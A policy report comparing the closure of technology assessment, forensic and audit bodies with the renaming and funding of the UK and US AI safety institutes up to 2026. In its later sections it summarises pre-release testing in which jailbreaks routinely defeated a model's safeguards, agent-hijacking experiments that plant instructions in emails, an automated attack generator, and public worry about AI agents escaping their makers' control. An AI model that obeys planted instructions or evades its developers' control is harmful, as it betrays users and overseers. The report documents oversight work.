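There is good evidence that Congress is short of expertise. In a survey of senior congressional staff that Graves cites, 81% rated access to high-quality policy expertise as very important, but 24% were very satisfied with their access to it. For the time and resources to understand policy questions, the figures were 67% and 6%. But the survey came two decades after the closure and covered all policy areas, so it cannot show how much of the dissatisfaction the Office would have prevented.

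The decline also has other causes. Congressional committees held 63% fewer hearings in 2015 and 2016 than in 1979 and 1980, and committee staff also began to shrink in the early 1980s, when the Office was in full operation. With fewer staff and hearings, Congress would probably have used the Office less even if the Office had survived.

Showing that the closure led to a bad decision would require a case where the Office would have reported in time and members would have acted on the report. The second condition is harder to meet. In a 2019 hearing Foster said that reading the Office's work on missile defence "could have saved taxpayers $25 billion". But Congress had that work while it was paying for the programme. The example shows how easily members can ignore good advice, and is little evidence of the harm from not having any. Physics Today concedes that nobody will ever know whether lawmakers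 would have paid more attention to climate change with the Office's assessments available.

GAO can measure the results of its audits by counting the recommendations that agencies carry out. Between 2019 and early 2025 the team's audits made 210 recommendations, and agencies had carried out 94 of them. A technology assessment offers options instead of recommendations, so GAO has no similar count for its assessments. That may give it a reason to prefer audits, especially when it has to justify its budget every spring.

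The Office needed to be right only occasionally to be worth its cost. Its last budget was about $33 million in 2018 money, so another 30 years would have cost around $1 billion. If it deserved even a fiftieth of the credit that Grassley gave it for the cut in synthetic fuels spending, that alone would have paid for those 30 years. It is harder to judge whether the same $33 million a year would now do more in a separate office or in GAO's team, because there is no reliable measure of the effect of either body's assessments.

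## British and European closures, 2011 to 2015

England lost its public forensic laboratories in 2012 and its public audit body for local government in 2015, and private firms took over much of the work in both cases. Denmark and Flanders also gave up their technology assessment bodies during this period. The effects of the English closures are easier to measure, because courts can overturn convictions that rested on bad blood tests and late audits can be counted. Nobody can say, for example, which laws the US Congress would have written with better advice.

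### Denmark and Flanders

The Danish Board of Technology began in 1986 as a temporary body. An Act of June 1995 replaced it with an independent public institution, a few months before the US Office closed. In November 2011 the directors of its sister organisations heard that the Board might be left out of the 2012 national budget. Their network, EPTA (2011), wrote to the president of the Danish parliament that closure could cut Denmark off from international work in which the Board had a leading role.

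The government went ahead and abolished the Board. The minister responsible later told the Danish Parliament that it had done so to free money for research, not because of any criticism of the Board's work. Members of the US Congress had said much the same in 1995.

The Danish organisation survived and became a non-profit foundation on 20 June 2012. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes this type of Danish foundation as living on commercial income and spending the proceeds on public purposes. The minister insisted that it operate on ordinary market terms, so clients now pay for its work. These clients include the European Union, and the foundation also runs projects with the United Nations, according to ZSI's *Fonden Teknologirådet (Denmark)*, a directory entry from an Austrian research centre. It still brings citizens, experts and officials together to discuss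 technologies.

The international isolation that EPTA feared therefore did not happen, and the foundation's foreign work may have survived best. Its advice to the Danish parliament is less secure. EPTA still lists that advice among the foundation's aims, but an organisation funded by contracts will mostly study what its clients want to know. If no client wants a study of a purely Danish question, the foundation has to find the money elsewhere or not do the study.

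The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, founded its own institute in 2000. According to EPTA, eight members of parliament and eight outside experts sat on its board. The Institute Society and Technology, as it became known after 2008, organised parliamentary hearings, surveys, citizens' conventions, theatre plays and technology festivals. In November 2010 the parliament's Bureau set up a working group from all the democratic parties to review three of the four institutes attached to the parliament. EPTA reports that on 24 October 2011 the Bureau decided to end the institute's activities by 31 December 2012.

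A scholarly review, *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, attributes the decision to close the institute to the Flemish government and dates it to 2012. EPTA's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and comes from the institute's own network. The review describes the closure as out of step with the growth of technology assessment elsewhere in Europe, and notes that people in French-speaking Wallonia were trying to set up their own institute at the time.

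Because Flanders did not turn its institute into a foundation, the institute's work for the parliament ended when the parliament's funding did. Politicians held half the seats on the institute's board, but this did not protect it, just as a bipartisan board had not protected the US Office. The Danish Board lost its statute and state funding but kept its staff's skills in use, whereas the US Office kept only its statute. The Danish outcome is the best of the three for anyone who wants the work to continue.

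### The end of the Forensic Science Service

The government-owned Forensic Science Service tested blood, DNA, fibres and other evidence for the police in England and Wales. In December 2010 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, announced that it would close the Service by March 2012. The Independent reported that the Service did nearly two-thirds of the forensic work in England and Wales at the time. The newspaper later reported that the Service had been losing millions of pounds a year and had made a series of blunders.

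Ministers expected private firms and police laboratories to absorb the Forensic Science Service's work. In July 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found that the government had not given enough thought to private firms' capacity or to the effect on research. The committee asked for at least six more months, according to UK Parliament's *MPs criticise government plans for Forensic Science Service closure*, but the Service closed in March 2012. The government assured the committee that the Service's work would go only to accredited private firms, meaning those an outside inspector had checked against the international standard for testing laboratories.

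The police then began to do more of the testing themselves. *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services* (2014), by the UK's National Audit Office, shows police spending on outside laboratories falling from £104 million in 2012-13 to an estimated £81 million in 2014-15. Over the same period, spending on in-house work, which includes fingerprinting, was rising from £113 million to £122 million. Outside spending fell partly because reported crime was down and forces had stopped asking laboratories to test a sample for everything. But private firms also complained that police laboratories competed unfairly, because they could use police buildings free of charge and put off meeting the accreditation standard.

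The National Audit Office could not settle that complaint because it found no data on what in-house work cost. Adding up a year's outside spending from the forces' published figures would have meant reading about 372 documents. The Home Office could have made forces report more but chose not to, on the grounds that they answered to local commissioners. It had closed a loss-making service without any way to tell whether the replacement was cheaper. MPs had already criticised the government in 2013 for being slow to demonstrate value for money, according to UK Parliament's *Forensic science changes could jeopardise criminal justice system*.

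### Low prices and failing firms

Two small suppliers closed in 2017, a textile fibre laboratory and a digital evidence specialist. In January 2018 Key Forensic Services, a much larger firm, almost collapsed, and the police paid to keep it open for three months while it finished their cases. The Commons committee described these failures in a report that year. Gillian Tully, who then set quality standards for forensic work as the Forensic Science Regulator, told the committee that some contracts pushed suppliers towards the lowest price. She also said that some scientists had already lost their jobs once or twice and would not stay in the field indefinitely.

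Low prices also put firms that followed good practice at a disadvantage. The large accredited firms calculated that accreditation added 15% to 20% to their costs, and complained to Tully that they were losing contracts to cheaper firms that had not invested in it. Police forces tended to buy narrow tests one at a time, so a laboratory might report what was in a sample without anyone asking what the result meant for the case.

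Tully described the large private firms as "extremely compliant" with the standards, while police laboratories were far behind. Only 17 of 46 police providers had any accreditation for digital forensics by the October 2017 deadline. She thought that most forensic science in England and Wales was of good quality. The main problem was that this quality depended on firms that could barely afford to provide it.

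The Service had done research as well as casework, and the research had no obvious buyer once it closed. The MPs' 2013 inquiry found a chronic lack of funding for forensic research after the closure, according to Chemistry World's *UK science and technology committee warns that crimes may go unsolved*. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* (2019) still described research as under-resourced and uncoordinated, and proposed a national institute to direct it.

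Private firms have developed some new methods. Mark Pearse, a director of Eurofins Forensic Services, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that his company had raised its success rate in recovering DNA from fired ammunition from 4% to 54% (*Forensic science*, 2025). These are the company's own figures, but they fit the wider pattern, in which firms improve tests that police already buy and nobody pays for research into whether older techniques are scientifically valid.

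### Randox and what accreditation missed

In January 2017 Randox Testing Services, a private laboratory in Manchester, found irregularities in its own data and reported them to the police. Staff were suspected of altering data from drug tests on blood samples. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *National operation to retest manipulated forensic samples continues* (2018) reported more than 10,500 possibly affected cases from 42 police areas. By December 2018 the police had fully revisited about 2,700 of them, and the outcome had changed in at least 90 (about 3%), all road traffic cases. Prosecutors dropped 50 of these, and magistrates overturned convictions in the other 40.

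The error rate was low, but correcting the errors took years. The police chiefs blamed the delay on a shortage of independent laboratories that could retest the samples. Cannabis products in stored blood also break down, so a retest could come out below the legal limit even if the driver had been well over it, and some of the original results can never be verified.

Randox held accreditation throughout. Tully told MPs that the usual quality checks had not uncovered the malpractice. The laboratory lacked the additional accreditation to her codes, which require staff to separate certain responsibilities. After the case, the accreditation body planned less predictable inspections that would trace results back to the raw data. Audits of the other major suppliers found no manipulation.

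All seven suspects had worked at Trimega Laboratories, a firm that went into administration in 2014, and three of them later worked at Randox, according to BBC News' *Police drop drug-testing probe over lack of funds*. A family court had already criticised Trimega, but the warning was not acted on. Family courts had no duty to tell the criminal justice system, and nobody kept a central record. A single public service might also have hidden mistakes, but it would have had one set of personnel files.

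Greater Manchester Police ended its seven-year investigation in November 2024 because it could not afford to review all the material. None of the seven people investigated will face charges unless the force reopens the case. Randox's *Response to Greater Manchester Police Decision* stresses that the company itself raised the alarm. This is true, and somewhat worrying, because the discovery depended on the firm's honesty.

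The regulator could do little at the time because the office had no legal power to investigate until July 2022 (Forensic Science Regulator, *Regulator's notification 07-2024*, 2024). MPs had asked for such powers in 2011 and again in 2013. By the time the regulator received them, drug-driving tests from another private laboratory, Synlab, had also gone wrong. In December 2022 the regulator concluded that none of Synlab's blood analyses for these prosecutions could be considered accurate (Forensic Science Regulator, *Lessons learnt review*). Synlab had already destroyed some of the samples, following standard practice.

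The Forensic Science Regulator could not order a laboratory to comply until October 2023. Its *Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to July 2025, shows that the regulator had not yet issued such an order. The outgoing regulator, Gary Pugh, wrote that organisations generally cooperated without one.

### From a market to one large firm

Pearse told an earlier UK parliamentary inquiry that the market open to private firms had halved in the six or seven years after the closure. He later estimated that it fell to a low of about £60 million to £65 million a year around 2019 and has since recovered to between £100 million and £110 million. He attributes the rise mainly to higher prices and better contract terms, which police forces accepted after a series of supplier crises, and much less to extra work. Without adjusting for inflation, outside spending is now roughly back to its level in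 the year after the Service closed, although the two estimates may not cover quite the same work.

The recovery came too late for Cellmark, another large supplier, which ran into financial difficulty in 2024. Its old contracts paid much less than its work cost. Police chiefs estimated that a disorderly exit would cost taxpayers about £30 million. Eurofins bought the company in August 2024 after the competition authority looked at the deal. Eurofins now provides more than 80% of external forensic services, according to *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's notice for its February 2026 report.

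The committee worries that the regulator might hesitate to punish a firm that the police cannot do without. The barrister James Miller notes in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026) that the regulator's office has only 14 staff and a budget that covers little beyond their pay. A company with 65,000 employees worldwide that earns about 2% of its income from forensic science could leave the field without much damage to itself.

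Rare skills were the worst affected. Fibre and footprint analysis are at risk because police no longer order enough of either to make them profitable. The forensic scientist Angela Gallop told the peers that investigators would never have solved the 1993 murder in London of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, without textile fibres. According to Pearse, a recent £40 million tender gave bidders so little space to describe their skills in ecology, a small and complex speciality, that price decided the outcome.

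Evidence storage lapsed in a similar way. Responsibility for keeping new evidence passed to 43 police forces. Lord Mair, chair of the Lords committee, wrote in PoliticsHome's *Forensic science in England and Wales is failing the public* that many cases now collapse, often because evidence is missing or damaged. In 2011 the chair of the Commons committee had warned that the Service's archive had no commercial value but was essential for solving old cases.

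A commercial firm has taken over part of the international work fairly smoothly. Pearse sits on the board of the European network of forensic institutes, and his company chairs one of its 17 working groups. In many other countries, a state laboratory does this work.

Pearse argues that funding matters more than ownership. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a public body, spent about €138 million in a year for a country of 18 million people and still has to work with private laboratories. Pearse has an interest in higher prices, but he is probably right that a public laboratory on the budgets of the 2010s would also have struggled. However, a public laboratory could hardly have gone bankrupt during a murder case, and ministers could have ordered it to keep a fibre expert.

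The government agreed in April 2026 to create a National Forensic Service. Miller notes that it will not be fully in place until 2034, 22 years after the old service closed. The peers had asked for an interim institute to preserve skills and coordinate research, but Miller found that the government's reply largely ignored this request.

### The Audit Commission

The Audit Commission appointed auditors for English councils, police and other local bodies, employed some of those auditors itself, and inspected how well local bodies performed. It opened in 1983 and closed on 31 March 2015. The government's page on the *Audit Commission* lists four successors, including the National Audit Office and a new company, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA).

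The dismantling had begun in 2010. According to RAND Europe, a research institute that the government hired to prepare an evaluation, the government first ended the Commission's inspections and assessments, then contracted out the audits that the Commission's own staff had carried out, and finally closed what remained under an Act of January 2014. The inspections stopped outright, but other organisations took over the other functions. PSAA took over the appointment of auditors and continued to publish a yearly summary of their results. PSAA's *Report on the results of auditors' work* (2015) covered 509 large bodies and 9,755 small ones. The National Audit Office took over the code that sets out what auditors must check.

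The new system seemed to work at first. PSAA's *Report on the results of auditors' work* (2016) found that auditors gave their opinions on time at 97% of parish councils, the smallest tier of local government, compared with 99% the year before. Then audits of larger bodies began to run late, as the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) shows.

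| Accounts for | Deadline | Audit opinions on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017-18 | 31 July 2018 | 87% |
| 2018-19 | 31 July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019-20 | 30 November 2020 | 45% |

The parish figures do not belong in the same series, because small bodies have much simpler accounts. The pandemic explains some of the last decline, but the government had allowed auditors four extra months that year, and the steepest drop came in July 2019, before Covid. The 487 local bodies together spend about £100 billion a year. When an audit is late, councillors have to set the next budget without knowing whether the last accounts were right.

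In December 2024, less than ten years after the Commission closed, the government announced that it would create a new public body, the Local Audit Office, to bring together functions it had divided in 2015, including the appointment of auditors.

### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

A review of either British market two or three years after the closure would have found warnings but little visible harm. Forensic suppliers began to fail five years after the public forensic service closed, and one firm reached a near-monopoly after twelve. Most local audits were on time three years after the Commission closed, but most were late two years after that. Governments opened the first AI safety institutes only in late 2023, so the private firms and non-profit groups that test AI models alongside them have not yet gone through a comparable period.

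AI testing resembles forensic science in having few buyers. Lord Mair attributes thin profits in forensics partly to the police being the only real customer. A handful of AI developers and governments could have the same power over an evaluator, and a developer, like a police force, can choose to do the work itself. An auditor hired by a developer is in a more awkward position, because the developer is paying for tests of its own conduct, which the police do not do. Local audit partly addressed this problem by having PSAA, rather than the council, appoint the auditor. That arrangement protected auditors from their clients but did not ensure that there were enough auditors.

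Secrecy makes errors in AI testing harder to find, because an outsider can repeat a test of an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. When the police doubted Randox's results, they could send the remaining blood to another laboratory. A defendant can also in principle hire an expert to challenge a test in court, although legal aid often pays too little for one. However, a stored AI model does not degrade as blood does, so a later tester could rerun the same test exactly if the developer has kept that version and the original tester has kept a record of the method.

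Forensic laboratories and auditors worked to long-established standards, and the failures happened anyway. AI testers have no settled standards, so buyers are less able to tell a careful test from a careless one. This may limit competition on price for now, because nobody can yet order an AI evaluation by product code as the police order a drug test. Once standards settle, buyers will find it easier to compare evaluators and to pick the cheapest. A standard that leaves out a rare but important danger could harm the people who test for it, as the police tenders harmed forensic ecologists.

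## AI safety institutes and their new names, 2023 to early 2026

The UK and US governments opened their AI safety institutes in late 2023, and in 2025 both removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Both institutes stayed open and kept testing models before release. Any loss is therefore harder to see than it was when the Forensic Science Service closed, so the evidence has to come from the institutes' mandates, funding and published work.

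### Access by agreement

Neither the UK nor the US institute has ever had the power to make developers hand over a model. The UK institute started with company pledges, and three years later Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still relied on developers' goodwill. The US institute originated in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and by mid-2026 Congress had still not put its role into law.

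In 2024 the US institute signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These let its staff see new models and suggest improvements before release, as *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* recounts. Under such agreements, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee, the government gets privileged access to models before and after release, and the two sides share results in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break the model's safeguards, something for which an ordinary customer could lose their account.

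Under this arrangement, developers get free testing from people who can consult the intelligence agencies, and the government sees models early. The testers' 2024 reports included findings unflattering to the developers, even though depending on the developers' goodwill could have made the testers lenient.

### A joint test in autumn 2024

Before Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, both institutes tested the model and gave the company their findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work, which covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests in each area and compared the results with those of the earlier Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

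The testers used four methods. For question answering, another model usually graded the answers and a person checked them. In agent tasks, the testers put the model in a virtual environment with software tools and let it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps. A scientific expert watched the model operate, to get a more detailed sense of its limits. Machine-learning experts wrote jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer a request its safeguards should block.

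| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% is the best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

On the American hacking test, the upgraded model solved 13 challenges and its best rival solved 14. That gap means very little, and NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. On multiple-choice biology research questions, the model did about as well as the others and, in most cases, well below human experts. When the US testers gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts. The UK institute did not publish its biology results, so readers could not compare them with the American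 ones.

Publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests, and the UK testers could also routinely get past them. NIST noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other systems, and that safeguards are only one of the ways a company can prevent misuse.

Anthropic had the results in time to act on them, but the public report came out on 19 November. Its customers had by then used the model for four weeks without seeing the results.

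The institutes repeated the exercise for OpenAI's o1 model and published the results in December 2024. Comparing the two reports shows how much scores depended on the testing set-up. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* used the upgraded Sonnet as one of its comparison models. That model had scored 57% on the American machine-learning test in November, but no comparison model averaged more than 49% in December on what appears to be the same test. On the UK's apprentice-level hacking challenges, the upgraded Sonnet scored 36% in November and the best comparison model scored 29%, but in December the best comparison model scored 46%.

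The models had presumably not changed in a month, but the testers had adjusted their prompts and tools because o1 had trouble using software. Similar adjustments probably explain much of the difference in results. The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary. Outsiders can check this kind of inconsistency only because the institutes published both reports, which is a good argument for publishing even imperfect results.

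These scores are now out of date. By 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was describing models that were significantly better at carrying out large-scale cyberattacks on their own.

### The UK's change of name

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a new focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

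Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek contrasted the announcement with the institute's launch goal to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Both accounts are partly right. The launch goal was broader than the new remit, but the published testing had already concentrated on dangerous capabilities, and neither of the 2024 joint reports included a test for bias. The UK government was therefore mostly giving up a stated aim rather than existing work.

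The same press release announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government was now seeking a partnership with a company whose models it tested. A separate unit negotiated the deal, so the agreement does not show that the institute had lost its independence.

### The US change of name

On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists much the same duties as before, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for national security risks.

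| Subject | Under the old name | Under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| UK: risks covered | All risks, including social harms | Weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech |
| UK: testing before release | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement |
| US: risks covered | AI risks broadly, with tests in biology, hacking and AI development | "Demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
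| US: testing before release | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement |
| US: foreign models | Published reports on American models | Assess rivals' models, including for hidden back doors and foreign influence |
| US: role abroad | Help governments agree on best practice | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance in standards |

The largest change is in the last row. The old institute cooperated with foreign governments on reducing AI risks, whereas the new centre has to represent American interests against those governments when they want to regulate American products. One body can do both, but foreign counterparts now have some reason to ask which role their American colleagues are filling in a given meeting.

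By March 2026, the NIST slides listed five focus areas for the centre: adoption of AI across the US economy, conditions abroad that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment is closest to the old mission, and the rest mainly concern the country's commercial and strategic position.

The centre changed even less with its third name than with its second. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

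### The international network

Governments that had set up similar bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides the UK with such organisations, including France and Japan.

Before that meeting, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used standard tests of arithmetic, reading comprehension and knowledge in fourteen languages, and their experts met weekly to share what they had learned. NIST reported that the arithmetic and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run the same test in three places.

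In February 2025 the US administration scrapped plans for the institute's staff to attend the Paris AI summit, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, an encyclopaedia article. But the US stayed in the network. By early 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST was announcing its list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI. The new name describes the 2024 trial better than the old one. It also suits a US government that prefers to talk about measurement, and the network may well have survived because its members could agree on a technical task.

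### Money and staff

Sources seem to disagree about how much more funding the UK institute has than the American centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the UK institute "almost six times" as much, while other comparisons give it eight times as much. The difference between these figures comes almost entirely from a loan.

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. Counting half of the loan, its total for the year was about $15 million.

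These are about £60 million to £67 million a year at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the UK's June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, which would be £60 million a year if spread over four years. So the two comparisons describe much the same UK budget, and the ratio depends on whether the loan is counted.

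Neither the appropriation nor the loan resulted from the new name. Congress gave the institute $10 million in March 2024, before it was renamed, and IFP points out that the loan also came before the change. The fund approved the loan for a narrower purpose, mainly building tests and best practices for the government's own use of AI. The loan covers only two years, so the centre's budget would fall by a third in 2027 if nothing replaced it. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million, which would be a real increase, with $16 million of it for faster testing and for studying Chinese models. But IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. The UK already spends close to that amount.

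Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. If both ratios are right, the UK spends nearly twice as much per employee. Part of the difference is that UK AISI also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants. IFP puts the full annual cost of one technical specialist at the US centre at about $350,000. At that price, $15 million would employ about 43 people, leaving nothing for computing.

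The UK institute's funding has since grown again. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, half as much again as the 2025 settlement. The institute had moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up its parent department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Its stated mission survived both changes. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025) and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page of late 2026 both describe it, in nearly the same words, as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks.

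### The US centre's work to spring 2026

The centre's technical work continued through the change of name. In January 2025, while still a safety institute, it published experiments on agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. The staff built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files.

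They later built an automated attacker, which uses an evolutionary search to find stronger attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. A fixed list of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. The centre then used the system to compare American and Chinese models, and the Chinese ones were much more vulnerable, according to the NIST slides.

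Its best-known reports from this period were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The centre first evaluated several of the company's leading models and reported that they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. In April 2026 it evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre needed no agreement with the company to test them.

The focus of the guidelines changed more than the testing did. In early 2025 the safety institute was still drafting advice to developers on managing dangerous misuse, including the creation of biological weapons. The centre's newer documents mostly advise people who run tests. A January 2026 draft covered automated evaluations and was open for comment until the end of March. Another document argued that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, which would have helped readers of the 2024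 reports. A third covered monitoring models after release.

The centre was also planning guidance to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Protecting developers' investment is a legitimate aim, but it does much less for the public than advice on biological weapons.

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, evaluate the AI tools it offers to other agencies. CAISI also chaired a taskforce on national security risks that included the National Security Agency and the departments of energy, homeland security and war. Experts from several of these agencies had helped test o1 in 2024.

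In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the centre, bringing the number of participating developers to five. The Commerce Department had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its new directives. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. The centre therefore had better access to models in May 2026 than the safety institute ever had.

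### Whether "safety" went in substance

The day after the American announcement, Carvao (2025) wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation but that the commitment to standards was intact. A month later Carvao called the new name a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. Critics of the UK change made similar points. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the rebrand a significant change of mission, and AI Now, a research institute often critical of the industry, objected to the turn towards defence.

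MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the testing to go on and so had a reason to treat its continuation as settled. But later reporting supports MacKenzie's view on testing. In 2026, two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as it always had.

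Carvao's argument is stronger on accountability. NIST's two joint reports with the UK on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both date from 2024. The evaluations of named models that NIST lists between June 2025 and April 2026 are all of DeepSeek models. A 2025 post described the centre's collaboration with American developers, and the confidential results may have led them to fix serious faults. But the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and published only a handful, so outsiders could learn more from it about Chinese models than about the American models most of them used. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments.

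## The US AI centre since April 2026

Between April and November 2026 the US centre lost two directors and changed its name again, and the White House gave part of its work to the security agencies. Congress had no part in these changes. The votes by which Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment are on the public record, whereas much of what outsiders know about what happened at the centre comes from unnamed officials.

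### Three directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April. The White House removed him four days later, a decision Transformer links partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in the same year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

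Rejecting directors for past work at a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned to do it at the companies that build them. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

Chris Fall took over the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary. He resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce Department official indicated that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. According to Bennet, the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

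### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Most of it is about defending computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can hack and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models early.

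The three are the Treasury, the War Department and Homeland Security. The War Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. All three have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses the centre but does not lead any of the work.

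The departments also have to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on computer security, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the War Department. Commerce is not on this list, so the government's main AI testing unit has no guaranteed say in which models the scheme covers.

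Outsiders cannot read the classified benchmark, but the centre has published results from tests that probably resemble it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes one of them, ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the test around 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a faulty copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from making the program crash to running any code on the target.

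A developer that thinks its model might be covered can ask the government to determine whether it is. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. The period therefore ends with the first release to outside partners, which may come well before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave access for only a few hours would still be within the terms. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

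All of this is voluntary. Under the order, section 3 cannot be read as requiring a licence or permit to release a model. Developers decide whether to take part and when to release, and the order sets no penalty for ignoring a bad result.

### Dangers the order leaves out

Section 3 covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen, although officials were worried about biological weapons as well as cyberattacks that month.

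The centre is the obvious body to test for everything else, because its agreements with developers are separate from the order. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's work with the centre and UK AISI as covering national security and public safety risks. However, the centre's published work on biology is fairly limited. For the GLM-5.2 report, staff put sensitive biological questions to several models and found that the Chinese model answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models. They recorded whether a model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were correct. This is a reasonable test of a model's safeguards, but it does not show how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

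Answering that question means measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. In November the centre published draft guidance on this, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so an agreed method is still some way off.

The order also does nothing about AI agents that escape their makers' control, which were worrying the public by the autumn. The centre has published useful practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and testing, but no one has to follow them. Federal testing for anything other than hacking still depends on voluntary agreements and a small team without a permanent director.

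### Which reports stopped

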